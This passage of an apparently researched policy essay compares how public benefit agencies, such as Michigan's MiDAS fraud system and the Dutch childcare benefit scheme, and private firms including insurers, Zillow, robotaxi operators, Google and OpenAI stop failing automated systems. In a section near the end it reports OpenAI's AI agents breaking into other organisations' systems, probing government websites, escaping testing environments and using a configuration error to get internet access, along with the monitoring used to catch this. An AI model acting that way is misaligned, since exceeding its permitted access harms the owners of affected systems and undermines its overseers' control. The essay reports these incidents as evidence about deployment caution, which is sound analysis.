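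Officials were best placed to see the harm. Several senior officials testified that it had troubled them for years, but they put little of this in writing to their ministers. Weekers and Wiebes both complained of a "layer of clay" through which information did not rise. That account suits former ministers, and the documents only partly support it. In November 2014 Wiebes wrote in the margin of a memo that an outsider would wonder why parents had to repay everything. He then agreed to telephone Asscher if social affairs officials refused to change the rule. They refused, but nobody told Wiebes, and he forgot about the matter.

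The split between the two ministries made this easier. The tax authority believed only a change in the law would help, and the ministry responsible for the law was busy designing a replacement for the whole benefit, a plan it abandoned in 2018. Van Dam (2020), the committee's chairman, said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* that there was always someone else who had to take the first or the final step.

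Parents could not switch to another provider (exit), so they depended on complaining (voice), which the division made difficult. It often did not tell parents which documents were missing, and it left objections in the CAF 11 case unanswered for up to two years. People selected by the risk model filed only 3,700 objections, although staff had reduced or stopped the benefit in at least 55,000 cases. Many of those decisions may have been correct, but the low number of objections also fits the theory of exit and voice.

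The CAF 11 parents were better placed because they had used the same childminding agency and many shared a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, who could show that their cases followed a pattern. Even so, the Ombudsman twice sent her to the tax authority's complaints department, the second time in March 2016, before opening an investigation that November. She won in court in March 2017 and then took the case to Omtzigt. By 24 December 2019, more than five and a half years after the division decided to stop their benefits, 280 of the 287 parents who qualified had received compensation.

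Parents in similar cases waited longer, although the division had treated them in much the same way. In the summer of 2019 Snel knew that the authority was still forcibly collecting their debts, and he let it continue until parliament objected in November. Parents who complained alone mostly received another request for documents. Complaints substituted for exit here only when a lawyer, journalists or members of parliament could connect them and demand an answer.

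The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. In the debate that followed, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021), one member warned that replacing one or a few people would not solve the problem. The 2024 inquiry concluded that another such scandal could happen tomorrow. Seven months later, Stultiens (2024) quoted that conclusion to the government in *Vragen van het lid Stultiens (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister-President* and asked why it was taking so long to prevent another scandal.

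## MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software find people guilty of fraud, which went further than Robodebt's use of software to raise debts. The agency pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs, and they cannot apply anywhere else. On October 1, 2013, it replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million. Until August 7, 2015, MiDAS could decide that a claimant had committed fraud, add a penalty and start collecting the money without any review by staff.

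### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

The agency did not publish the rules that MiDAS followed. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reconstructs them from court documents and interviews with lawyers. The software searched up to six years of records for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. When it found one, it sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed 10 days for a reply. Most people looked at that account only while they were receiving benefits, so someone whose claim had ended years earlier was unlikely to see the questions. The agency then sent the claimant a letter with a fraud finding, but many people had moved and never received it. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

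Replying in time did not always help. The Detroit Free Press' *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency* (2016) describes a state audit of how MiDAS reached its findings, some of which were based on answers to innocuous questions, such as whether a person had applied for benefits because they needed the money.

Lawyers for the claimants identified two error-prone rules. One spread a person's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before losing his job in early February. The agency divided this by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded he had earned $723.62 each week, including the weeks when he was unemployed. The other rule treated the employer's account as correct whenever it conflicted with the claimant's. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit her cleaning job, which would have made her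 ineligible. She believed the company had let her go, but the agency demanded more than $13,000 from her.

The demands were large because state law added interest and a 400% penalty to the benefits that the agency wanted back. A person who had received $4,000 would owe at least $20,000.

*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022) describes Grant Bauserman's case in detail. He drew unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. On December 3, 2014, the agency sent him two notices, one stating that he had been ineligible and the other that he had deliberately misled it or hidden information. It demanded $19,910, of which less than $4,000 was for benefits he had received if the full penalty applied.

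Bauserman appealed on time through the agency's website. The agency forwarded his appeal to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. The agency took his tax refund on June 16, 2015, while the dispute was still unresolved. He sued on September 9. Three weeks later, after finally reviewing the information he had submitted, the agency declared its December decisions "null and void". It later returned his money.

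Bauserman saw the accusation in time to appeal, but Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of his only after the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. The agency was charging him $22,000, and when he finally got through by phone, it told him he had missed the deadline to appeal. He declared bankruptcy and went without some of his diabetes treatments before a judge dismissed the charge. State auditors found that the agency failed to answer about 90% of the more than 260,000 calls it received in one month of 2014.

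### What the 93% measures

Most accounts of MiDAS give it an error rate of 93%, a figure from the agency's 2016 review. Staff re-examined 22,427 findings that the software had made on its own and overturned 20,965 of them (Associated Press, 2017). The agency's parent department then reviewed the rest, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives lower rates for a larger group.

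| Figure | Cases behind it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 22,427 fully automated findings | Share that the agency reversed in its first review |
| 85% | 40,195 fully automated findings | Share reversed by the end of the full review, in August 2017 |
| 44% | 22,589 findings that the software began and an investigator then handled | Share reversed in the full review |
| 70% | All 62,784 findings in the full review | Share reversed, with or without an investigator's involvement |
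| 8% | Fraud findings that claimants appealed | Share that judges upheld |
| About 40,000 people | Roughly 50,000 findings, as counted in May 2017 | People the agency had accused, rightly or wrongly |
| 49,910 people | The findings in the full review | A later count of the people accused |

The first batch apparently had a higher error rate than the rest. If the 40,195 automated findings include that batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the others. The 93% rate therefore does not apply to every case, but Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies it to more than 60,000 findings. That would make about 56,000 of them false, whereas the agency reversed 43,928, according to SBAM, a small business association.

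FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld only 8% of fraud findings on appeal, but they did not overturn all of the other 92%. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program* reports that judges reversed or dismissed 64% and sent 22% back to the agency for another look. People who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone accused, so these rates may not apply to all fraud findings.

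A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. In most of the reversed cases, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Some reversals reflected missing evidence. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging of quarterly wages, so the agency dropped cases that relied on it unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and many did not. Averaging accounted for 72% of the first 6,872 reversals among cases that staff had helped decide, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

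These explanations come from officials judging their own agency's work. Even if they are right, they do not justify the original findings, because fraud requires intent and a mismatch between two records is poor evidence of it.

Michigan's main reform was to require a person to make every fraud finding. But investigators had already been involved in 22,589 cases, and the agency still reversed 44% of them. An employee who relies on the same averaged wages as the software will repeat its mistake.

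### Penalties and the agency's finances

Michigan was short of money when it ordered MiDAS. *Unemployment Insurance Interest Liability* (Wolf and Holland, 2011) reports that in September 2011 the state owed the federal government $3.18 billion for loans to pay unemployment benefits, with about $106 million in interest due that month. In March 2011, Governor Rick Snyder had signed a law that cut the maximum period of benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and funded software to detect fraud. The state's unemployment agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud claims.

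The agency also benefited directly from the penalties it collected. Under the law in Justia's *2010 Michigan Compiled Laws* (2010), penalties went into a fund that paid for running the agency and for interest on the federal loans. The rule predates MiDAS, so nobody wrote it to profit from the software's mistakes.

The penalty account grew quickly. Kohl, a law professor who has represented accused claimants, reports a rise from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS started. Michigan Public's *State review* reports a rise from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, when the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, attributes the growth largely to money wrongly collected from workers.

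The refunds don't support that explanation. By August 2017 the agency was returning $20.8 million to people whose findings it had reversed, about 14% of the account's growth since 2011. *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019) explains that the account also receives penalties and interest from employers. The refunds may understate what the agency wrongly took, since lawyers dispute its review. In March 2020 the head of a law clinic told state senators that the agency was still pursuing close to 20,000 people whom MiDAS had accused. Even so, false findings probably produced only part of the money.

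Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, lists raising revenue among the state's aims and notes that an earlier audit had criticized the agency for not collecting fraud penalties for more than three years. This establishes a motive, but the evidence that revenue shaped the system's design is much weaker than in Australia and the Netherlands, where inquiries found savings estimates and targets in official papers. No comparable document has come to light in Michigan, though the lawsuits involved more than a million documents, including internal emails.

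Some of the software's errors cost the state money. It kept paying Gregory Saltzman benefits for months after he failed to register for work, which was a condition of receiving them, and the agency then accused him of fraud. Auditors later found that the agency had set penalties too low in about half of cases and might have missed $840 million, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. These mistakes look more like careless programming than a plan to maximize revenue.

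Revenue could still have prolonged the carelessness. The state opened almost 27,000 fraud cases in 2014, more than twice as many as in 2012, with penalties of $57 million, according to the Michigan House Democrats' *House Dems rail against bill plundering unemployment fund*. Managers could easily count those cases and penalties but not the false accusations among them, and this imbalance is a risk described in the theory of multiple tasks. On the available evidence, the revenue came after the design and gave the agency a reason not to question it.

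### The companies that built it

The agency hired three private companies to develop MiDAS and related software. These companies faced market competition, but their customer was the agency, so a claimant falsely accused of fraud could not take business away from them.

The vendor that built MiDAS maintained that it worked as the state had intended. In the vendor's account, quoted by Kohl, officials asked for a halt only when the problem "got to be a big enough issue in the papers". The vendor had an obvious interest in blaming its client, but a state report supports it on one point by describing MiDAS as designed to run without human intervention. According to Undark, nobody involved in making or approving the system, at the agency or the companies, admitted responsibility in the court documents then available.

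Using contractors also made the software harder to fix. In a response to auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) acknowledged that an aging system and dependence on its vendor had affected its ability to make necessary changes. Claimants had to rely on an agency that could not easily switch vendors.

### Fifteen months from warning to halt

Judges who heard individual appeals gave some of the earliest warnings. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, quotes a decision from April 29, 2014. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had told the agency that he had quit his job. It accused him of fraud anyway, then conceded at the hearing that he hadn't committed any. Judge Winston Wheaton blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system".

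In May, a state contractor, CSG Government Solutions, reported that the original documents were often missing for cases transferred from the old computer. Another judge wrote in July that MiDAS could not read information in a claimant's file. In September, CSG reported that the scanning software was not fully integrated with MiDAS, so the system could overlook evidence people had mailed or faxed. In its reports, CSG mostly praised the system's efficiency. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting for a judge.

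The agency ended fully automated fraud findings on August 7, 2015, a little over 15 months after Wheaton's decision. Full automation had lasted 22 months. Robodebt took five years to stop, though only a comparison with private companies can show whether 15 months is slow. As in Australia, each judge could correct only the case before them, and the agency kept using the software on everyone else.

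Ending the automation did not cancel the earlier fraud findings. In April 2016 Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, asked the governor to have them all reviewed. The governor's office replied that state law prevented it from reopening cases more than a year old, but the US Department of Labor disagreed in cases where the agency had broken federal rules, according to Michigan Public (2016). WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* (2016) reported that the federal government could withhold $100 million if the state refused. The first review followed that year. An agency without competitors can still lose its funding, and that threat may put some of the same pressure on it that losing customers puts on a company.

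The full review ended in August 2017, more than three years after Wheaton's decision. If collecting on false findings counts as harmful use, that period is a fairer measure of how long the harmful use took to stop, though for some people it lasted longer. Colvin waited until early 2020 for a judge to dismiss her case. By then a sheriff's office had turned her down for a job because of the fraud charge and the debt.

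### Suing the state for damages

A company that wrongly took people's money could expect to pay damages. Governments are often legally immune from such claims, and the limits of that immunity were unclear in Michigan. In a 1987 case, four justices of the state's supreme court agreed that people could seek damages for violations of the state constitution "in appropriate cases", but the court did not settle which cases those were.

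Bauserman sued on behalf of everyone in his position, arguing that the agency had taken their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard. The state replied that he had no claim because it had refunded his money, and that he had missed the six-month deadline to sue. In 2017 an appeals court agreed that he was too late, counting from the agency's notice, which came nine months before the lawsuit. The supreme court reversed this in 2019, counting instead from when the agency took his tax refund, less than three months before he sued.

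That ruling allowed the case to continue, but with fewer claimants. The Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* explains that only people who first lost money on or after March 9, 2015, six months before the lawsuit, could take part. Anyone who had lost money during the first 17 months of full automation was too late to join.

On July 26, 2022, the court ruled 4–3 that the claimants could seek damages. People can now sue the state for violating their constitutional rights unless the constitution assigns enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. The majority reasoned that a right without a remedy is only a "voluntary obligation". Justice David Viviano dissented, arguing that the legislature, not the courts, has the power to create such claims.

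The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024. According to Carr, about 3,000 people shared it, or roughly 6% of those the agency had accused. The settlement comes to about $455 for each of the 43,928 findings that the agency reversed, compared with the $19,910 the agency had demanded from Bauserman. The earlier refunds only returned money that the state should not have had.

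This was a weak penalty for error, and it came more than ten years after MiDAS started. Officials planning the system had little reason to expect it, and few of them were likely to still be in charge when it came. Julia Dale, who became director in October 2021, was the agency's eleventh leader in eleven years, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023). Lawmakers did more to limit future harm by cutting the fraud penalty for claimants from 400% to 100%, which is still among the highest in the country.

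### The replacement system

The agency kept using MiDAS for another 11 years, with staff making the fraud findings. In 2022 it planned to spend $78 million over ten years on a replacement from the consulting firm Deloitte, and Gardner (2022) reported that the new system would be running by 2025. The system, MiUI, missed that date. SBAM's *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency Delays the Rollout of MiUI System* (2025) describes the postponement of the first stage, for employers, which had been due in December 2025.

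That stage opened on February 23, 2026, and the part for claimants followed on November 9, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *General MiUI Questions*. The agency says it split the launch to allow more focused testing and reduce the risk of disruption. The staged launch suggests at least some caution, though the delay by itself does not.

*Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that MiUI automates routine work so that staff can spend more time on complex claims. It will also check claims against other databases to identify fraud. Federal guidance now bars states from letting such software decide cases without human review. But the agency later reversed 44% of the findings that investigators made from MiDAS's matches, so regularly checking how many of MiUI's matches are wrong would be a more useful safeguard than human review.

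## Private deployments compared with the three public failures

Comparing the three public agencies with companies that have competitors helps test whether the agencies were unusually slow to stop using their software. Health insurers are the closest private counterparts because they also use software to help decide whether people get money they are counting on.

### Insurers and their patients

Medicare Advantage plans give older Americans their government-funded health benefits through a private insurer. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer has a reason to spend less on care. UnitedHealthcare is the largest seller of these plans, according to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. In 2020 its parent, UnitedHealth Group, paid more than $1 billion for naviHealth, whose tool nH Predict estimates how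 long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center after leaving the hospital.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarizes an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which reported that UnitedHealth managers wanted rehabilitation stays kept within 1% of the tool's projection. The families of two dead patients sued on November 14, 2023. They allege that the tool overrode doctors' decisions, that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the tool's projections, and that patients had to pay up to $70,000 themselves to continue their care. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide.

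According to the complaint, patients win more than 90% of appeals, but only about 0.2% of members appeal. If those figures are right, an insurer that wrongly refused 1,000 stays costing $10,000 each could expect to pay for about two of them and save almost $10 million. The 90% is not an error rate for all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that in February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promises to members, whose policy documents said that doctors and clinical staff made these decisions. The families could therefore win without proving that the tool was inaccurate.

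The lawsuit has moved slowly since then. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that on March 9, 2026, the judge granted at least part of the families' requests in six of seven categories. In May the court moved the deadlines for gathering evidence and for seeking class-action status. UnitedHealth then tried to add a defense based on the rule that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families' lawyers objected that the deadline for new defenses had passed more than a year earlier. The company filed an amended answer on September 4.

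The best independent evidence is a US Senate committee report, cited by the insurance broker NFP, that linked claims software to a surge in refusals of care after a hospital stay. The Senate investigators found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for this care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase is a finding, not an allegation, but it does not show that the additional refusals were wrong or that nH Predict caused them.

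Cigna's tool, PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), checks whether a test or treatment matches the patient's diagnosis. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors used it to reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files, rejecting more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 at an average of 1.2 seconds each. In July 2023 patients sued, alleging that Cigna had broken a California law that requires individual review, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated federal law on employee benefits.

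*Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that in 2025 a judge let part of the case proceed because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. But he accepted Cigna's argument that three of the six named plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients rarely know whether software contributed to a refusal, so they can't easily complain about the software.

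A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from August 12 removed another plaintiff, leaving two. According to a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed later that month, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties were coordinating witness interviews with those in a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. Neither insurer appears to have withdrawn its tool.

Both insurers have competitors, but patients can seldom switch to one in time. Medicare Advantage members usually choose a plan once a year, and employers choose most workers' insurance. Someone whose insurer stops paying for a nursing home needs the money the next day. Insurers compete mostly before then, when customers can compare premiums but cannot see how carefully each company will review a claim. This rewards insurers for saving money by refusing claims with little review, but an insurer with no competitors would keep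 those savings too.

### Zillow's losses on houses

Zillow, an American property website, started buying and reselling homes in 2018, using software to predict what each would sell for. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2021 Zillow tried to catch up with Opendoor, its larger rival in this business, by raising its offers and stopping its pricing experts from overriding the software. This is the kind of carelessness that the racing models predict. In August Zillow cited its growing purchases as proof that its automated pricing was good for sellers, who were benefiting because Zillow was paying them too much.

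The first public sign of trouble came on October 17, when Bloomberg reported that Zillow would make no new offers for the rest of the year. The company blamed a labor shortage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). On November 2, Zillow announced that it was closing its home-buying business. Michigan Public reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices" was far greater than the company had expected.

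Zillow Group (2021) reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home it had bought that quarter. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million the following quarter. The homes division lost $422 million in three months, according to Inman (2021). Shareholders bore the losses, and a quarter of Zillow's staff lost their jobs as a result.

Zillow probably took longer than 16 days to react, because its experts had lost their power to override the software months earlier. Even so, Zillow left the market while its main rival stayed in. It left to protect its own money, so its exit is weak evidence of how it would have treated a fault that harmed only its customers.

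### Robotaxis and regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), competed with Waymo to run driverless taxis in San Francisco. GM had told investors that Cruise could earn $1 billion a year by 2025, so Cruise faced pressure to move fast from its owner as well as its rival. The city's fire chief warned in August 2023 that robotaxis had interfered with firefighters 55 times that year. State regulators let both companies expand anyway. On August 18, a day after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

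On October 2, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service in other states two days later, which was 24 days after the crash and about ten weeks after the DMV asked it to cut its fleet.

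A law firm that Cruise hired found no proof that employees had deliberately misled regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash and paid a $500,000 penalty. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

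Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has stopped freeway rides twice in 2026. It was also aiming for one million paid rides a week by the end of the year. SFist (2026) quotes a rider who posted videos of a frightening freeway trip that spring and warned that the cars "are not ready for highways".

Waymo reported 13 incidents in construction zones in April and May, according to Curry (2026) in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. In Phoenix, its cars drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that an internal safety committee then suspended freeway driving there. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that the company announced a pause in several markets on May 21, at most about seven weeks after the first of the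 13 incidents. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June.

Waymo later resumed freeway rides, but on November 11 the DMV barred its cars from California's freeways. Three had entered a construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the DMV saw an imminent hazard to public safety because the incidents had continued despite the corrective steps Waymo took after similar ones on May 18. The second halt came almost six months after a clear warning, although the cars were off the freeways for part of that time.

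Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, points out that the DMV's order covers only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides elsewhere. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*. Waymo was therefore more cautious than the order required, though only after the regulator acted.

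Unhappy riders can switch to Uber, but a road worker can't choose which cars approach the work site. Competition for riders protects that worker only if riders care about the danger to other people. A regulator can withdraw a company's permit on the worker's behalf.

### Google after ChatGPT and OpenAI under pressure

Google's chatbots are a rare chance to compare one company before and after a serious rival appeared. Google announced LaMDA, a conversational AI model, in May 2021. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives repeatedly refused its developers' requests to make it more widely available because it did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards. Two of those developers left and founded a chatbot company. In August 2022, Google let small groups try LaMDA in a restricted app.

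OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In January 2023, The New York Times reported that Google planned to speed up its reviews of AI products for fairness and safety. Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on February 6, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. An advertisement showed Bard giving a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21.

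Bloomberg reported that one employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked Google not to launch it. It also reported that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled a risk assessment that concluded Bard was not ready. She replied that she had added to the assessment's list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

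Google's case supports the assumption best. Google was close to a monopoly in web search, and a US court later ruled that it had illegally maintained one. It held its chatbot back for 18 months, then launched it within four months of the success of a competitor, ChatGPT. But caution may not have been the only reason for the delay, since a chatbot that answered questions directly could have reduced Google's income from search advertising. Google may also have hurried partly because ChatGPT had shown that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes, which lowered the risk to Google's reputation.

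OpenAI has since paused work while facing strong rivals. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped one type of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Staff must pause a training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

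A second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company's monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

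The September pause disproves the strongest claim about competition, that a company with close rivals can never stop. It is weaker evidence that competition does no harm, because pausing for 11 days sets a company back much less than pausing for several months. OpenAI was also under pressure from outside the market. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that lawmakers were urging AI companies to slow down. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. If the company's later account is right, the pause began five days before the announcement, so the publicity that day cannot have caused it.

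These were pauses in training, not withdrawals of a product in use. They are still relevant to caution because the agents had reached other organizations' real systems. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped their testing environments, so the company seems to have stopped only after many warnings.

### Who bears the loss

The time to stop in this table runs from different kinds of warning, so only large differences mean much.

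| Case | Time to stop | Who could leave | Who paid | What ended the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's income averaging | 5 years | Nobody | Benefit recipients, then taxpayers | The prospect of a court ruling |
| Dutch all-or-nothing recovery | More than 7 years | Nobody | Parents, then taxpayers | Pressure from the press and parliament |
| Dutch risk model | 2 years and 7 months | Nobody | Applicants, then taxpayers | A need for its staff elsewhere |
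| MiDAS's automated fraud findings | 15 months | Nobody | Claimants, then taxpayers | Bad publicity, by the vendor's account |
| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | No known end, 3 years after the lawsuit | Members, usually once a year | Patients, according to the lawsuit | Nothing so far |
| Cigna's PxDx | No known end, more than 3 years after the lawsuit | Employers, but few patients | Patients, according to the lawsuit | Nothing so far |
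| Zillow Offers | 16 days from the first public sign | Home sellers | Shareholders and staff | The company's losses |
| Cruise | 24 days from the crash | Riders, but not other road users | An injured pedestrian, then GM | A regulator's suspension |
| Waymo on freeways, first halt | About 7 weeks at most | Riders, but not other road users | Waymo, in lost rides and repairs | The company's decision |
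| Waymo on freeways, second halt | Almost 6 months | Riders, but not other road users | Waymo, in lost rides | A regulator's order |
| Google's Bard | Launched despite staff warnings | Any user | Alphabet's shareholders, after the advertisement | Nothing; Google renamed it Gemini in 2024 |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | Unknown | Customers, but not owners of affected websites | OpenAI, in time and computing | The company's decision |

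Several of the private deployments ended within weeks, while the public systems took between 15 months and seven years to end. This is evidence against the idea that competition makes organizations slower to stop, but it doesn't show that competition makes them careful, because the quick cases involve houses and cars and the slow public ones involve benefits. The insurers are a better match for the agencies. They have competitors, yet their tools have been in dispute for longer than MiDAS's automated findings lasted after the first warning.

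One explanation for both the insurers and Zillow is that an organization stops a failing deployment quickly when it bears the loss itself, and slowly when the loss falls on people who cannot leave, whether or not it has competitors. Zillow's errors appeared in its own accounts within a quarter. A wrongly refused insurance claim improves the insurer's accounts, just as a false debt improved those of the Robodebt scheme. The Dutch risk model also fits this explanation, since the division shut it down when running it took staff away from a growing backlog.

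This explanation does not fully account for the robotaxi cases, where the people in most danger were outsiders who could not leave, yet both companies stopped fairly soon. Regulators could take away the companies' permits, so the companies stood to lose if they endangered other people. Health insurers have regulators too, but neither of these tools has led to its owner losing the right to sell insurance.

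Bard fits this explanation less well. Google launched it six weeks after one wrong answer caused a very large loss for Alphabet's shareholders. Its managers presumably expected to lose more by falling behind. A company that bears the losses from its mistakes still weighs them against the losses from waiting, which rivals can increase. Competition therefore still plays a role under this explanation, though a smaller one.

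The visibility of errors could also explain much of this pattern. Everyone nearby can see a robotaxi in a construction zone, and someone may film it. A wrongful refusal looks like a correct one until somebody examines the file. Zillow could compare its software's forecasts with market prices within months, whereas an agency or insurer may never learn whether a person it refused was entitled to the money. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need cases in which the harm was easy to see but fell on people who couldn't go elsewhere, or was hard to see but fell on the organization.

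The insurers' part of the comparison is also provisional. If the courts find that nH Predict and PxDx worked properly, UnitedHealth and Cigna had no faulty tools to stop using. If the insurers settle, as Michigan did, the public may never learn whether the tools worked properly.

### What a collection of failures leaves out

Nearly all these cases are well known because something went wrong. An insurer whose software approves valid claims faster does not attract an investigation, and neither does a benefits agency that tests a system and quietly fixes it. If 1% of public deployments and 10% of private ones ended in scandal, a writer who picked three scandals from each sector would not see that difference in rates.

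Waymo is an exception because it publishes the distance its cars have driven. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That record is relevant when judging its freeway failures, but it does not excuse leaving a known fault unfixed. There is no comparable figure for automated benefit decisions or insurance refusals across either sector.

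The public failures also look worse because more is known about them. The Royal Commission published a detailed account of what officials knew about Robodebt. The first warning, an internal note from November 2014, became public only because of an official inquiry. Cigna's documents have gone to the opposing lawyers, and a settlement could keep most of them private. An equally early warning about a private system might never become public, which would make the company look faster to respond than it was.

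Measuring from the first prominent public criticism makes the comparison fairer. Robodebt took almost three years to stop, from press reports in December 2016 to November 2019. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule lasted about two years and four months after the Ombudsman's August 2017 report. The insurers' tools have lasted more than three years since the lawsuits. On this measure, most of the apparent advantage of having competitors disappears for organizations that decide whether to pay people.

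No published analysis seems to use databases of AI incidents to compare how carefully public and private organizations deploy AI, or how soon they stop. These databases could offer a larger and less selective sample, though the best known, the AI Incident Database, collects mainly press reports. It names the organization that deployed each system, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has developed a classification of the database's entries that includes whether the system was in public-sector use.

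Even a reliable count of incidents would not settle the question without the number of systems each sector uses. Suppose a database held 60 incidents from companies running 6,000 systems and 20 from public agencies running 1,000 (the figures are invented). Companies would have three times as many incidents, but their rate would be 1%, compared with 2% for agencies.

Reporting rules distort the counts further. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but no similar federal rule requires insurers to report each wrongful refusal by their software. Freedom of information laws help journalists examine public agencies but not private companies. Sorting incidents into public and private would also put a private water monopoly in the same group as a chatbot company. A useful comparison would need to list all the systems that similar organizations use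 and record how many rivals each organization has before counting the failures.

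## Audits of AI safeguards and records of cancelled projects

US federal agencies publish lists of the AI systems they use, including many that have never caused a scandal. These lists show how the agencies, which have no market competitors, responded when they had to add safeguards to their riskiest systems by a fixed date or stop using them.

### Safeguards by April 3, 2026

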